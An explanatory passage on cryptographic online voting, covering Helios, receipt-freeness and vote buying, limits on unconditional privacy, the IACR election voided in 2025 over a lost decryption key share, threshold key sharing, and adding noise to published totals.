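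Helios, an online voting system, works broadly this way. According to lecture slides from the National Technical University of Athens, its users don't need to trust anyone for a correct count, but they must trust the trustees for privacy. They also have to trust their own computers, since a corrupted one can display whatever an attacker wants.

### Proofs that a vote-buyer could use

The voter's random number r can serve as a receipt. If a nurse gives r to a vendor, he can compute g<sup>r</sup> and h<sup>r</sup>, compare them with the pair she posted, and see how she voted. He can then pay her for her vote. A system is receipt-free if voters cannot prove to anyone else how they voted.

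Chevallier-Mames, Fouque and colleagues proved in *On Some Incompatible Properties of Voting Schemes* that this flaw extends beyond one design. If anyone can verify the count, each posted ballot must correspond to exactly one vote. Without private channels, everything that went into the ballot is either public or known to the voter, so she can always prove her vote by revealing her secret values.

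Private channels can avoid the problem. An official could privately re-randomise each encrypted ballot so that the voter no longer knows all the random numbers in it. A polling booth prevents a buyer from watching. Some online systems count only a voter's last ballot, so someone who voted under pressure can vote again later, but this helps only if the person applying the pressure leaves before voting closes.

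Receipt-freeness matters more in some votes than in others. Chevallier-Mames and colleagues argue that large-scale vote buying is hard to hide in a national election. On a company board, a dishonest shareholder with 40% of the votes may need to buy only another 10%.

### Encrypted ballots that someone opens later

Encryption hides a vote only until someone can break it. Chevallier-Mames and colleagues define a stricter standard, unconditional privacy, under which even someone with unlimited computing power can never learn more than the total reveals. They proved that a system that publishes who voted cannot provide both unconditional privacy and universal verifiability unless every registered voter takes part.

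The proof uses subtraction. Suppose the public board holds 101 encrypted ballots with a total of 44 for A and 57 for B. An attacker with unlimited computing power removes the nurse's ballot. The other 100 ballots still form a valid election, so they have one correct total, and the attacker can compute it. If it is 44 to 56, the nurse voted for B. The argument fails if the count is valid only when every registered voter has voted, but then one person could block an election by not voting.

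Real attackers do not have unlimited computing power, but they can copy the board today and wait for better methods. The encryption described above would not withstand a large quantum computer. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) recounts that in December 2026, US agencies said AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, though the agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat. Ten years of privacy may be enough for a vote on which records system to use, but a vote on dismissing a colleague may need to stay secret for longer.

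Some designs protect votes unconditionally from other voters but let the authorities open every ballot if they all collude. Clinics that trust those authorities more than they trust today's encryption might prefer such a design.

### The cryptologists who lost a key

Splitting a key also creates new ways to fail. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a society of cryptographers, used Helios to fill seven posts, according to heise online's *WTF*. Three trustees each held a share of the key, and opening the total required all three shares. After a month of voting, one trustee had irretrievably lost his share, so the association had to repeat the election, as Schneier (2025) reported in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. The encryption had worked as designed, but because it required all three shares, one ordinary mistake made the result unreadable.

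For the new election, any two of the three shares were enough to decrypt. One way to do this is to make the secret key the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis and give each trustee a different point on that line. Two points determine the line, while one point gives no information about where the line crosses the axis. But two trustees can then decrypt individual ballots together, which the original rule was meant to prevent.

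The next table assumes that each trustee independently has a 2% chance of losing their share.

| Shares needed | Trustees who can collude without opening ballots | Shares that can be lost | Chance that nobody can open the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 2 | 0 | 5.9% |
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.12% |
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.008% |

Adding two trustees and requiring three shares would have kept the original protection against collusion and allowed decryption even if two shares were lost. This arrangement needs five independent people, and each clinic could supply one. Turner, writing for the news site Digit, reports that the association also introduced clearer written procedures and replaced the trustee, who had resigned.

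### What the total still reveals

Encryption hides votes during the count, but it does not change what people can infer from the result, so a unanimous total still reveals how everyone voted. But the network can choose which totals to decrypt. If it adds all 101 encrypted ballots before the trustees decrypt anything, no clinic learns even its own count. Clinic 4 then cannot subtract its own count from a merged figure, unless its staff tell one another how they voted.

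The trustees can also add noise before they decrypt a total. Each encrypts a random number and multiplies it into the encrypted sum, so nobody knows how much noise the published figure contains. The result keeps much of the accuracy a trusted counter would provide, and nobody sees the individual ballots. But a dishonest trustee could add 20 votes for A and call them noise, so staff would need proof that the trustees had drawn their numbers at random. Staff would also have to accept that the noise might change the winner even when every trustee is honest.
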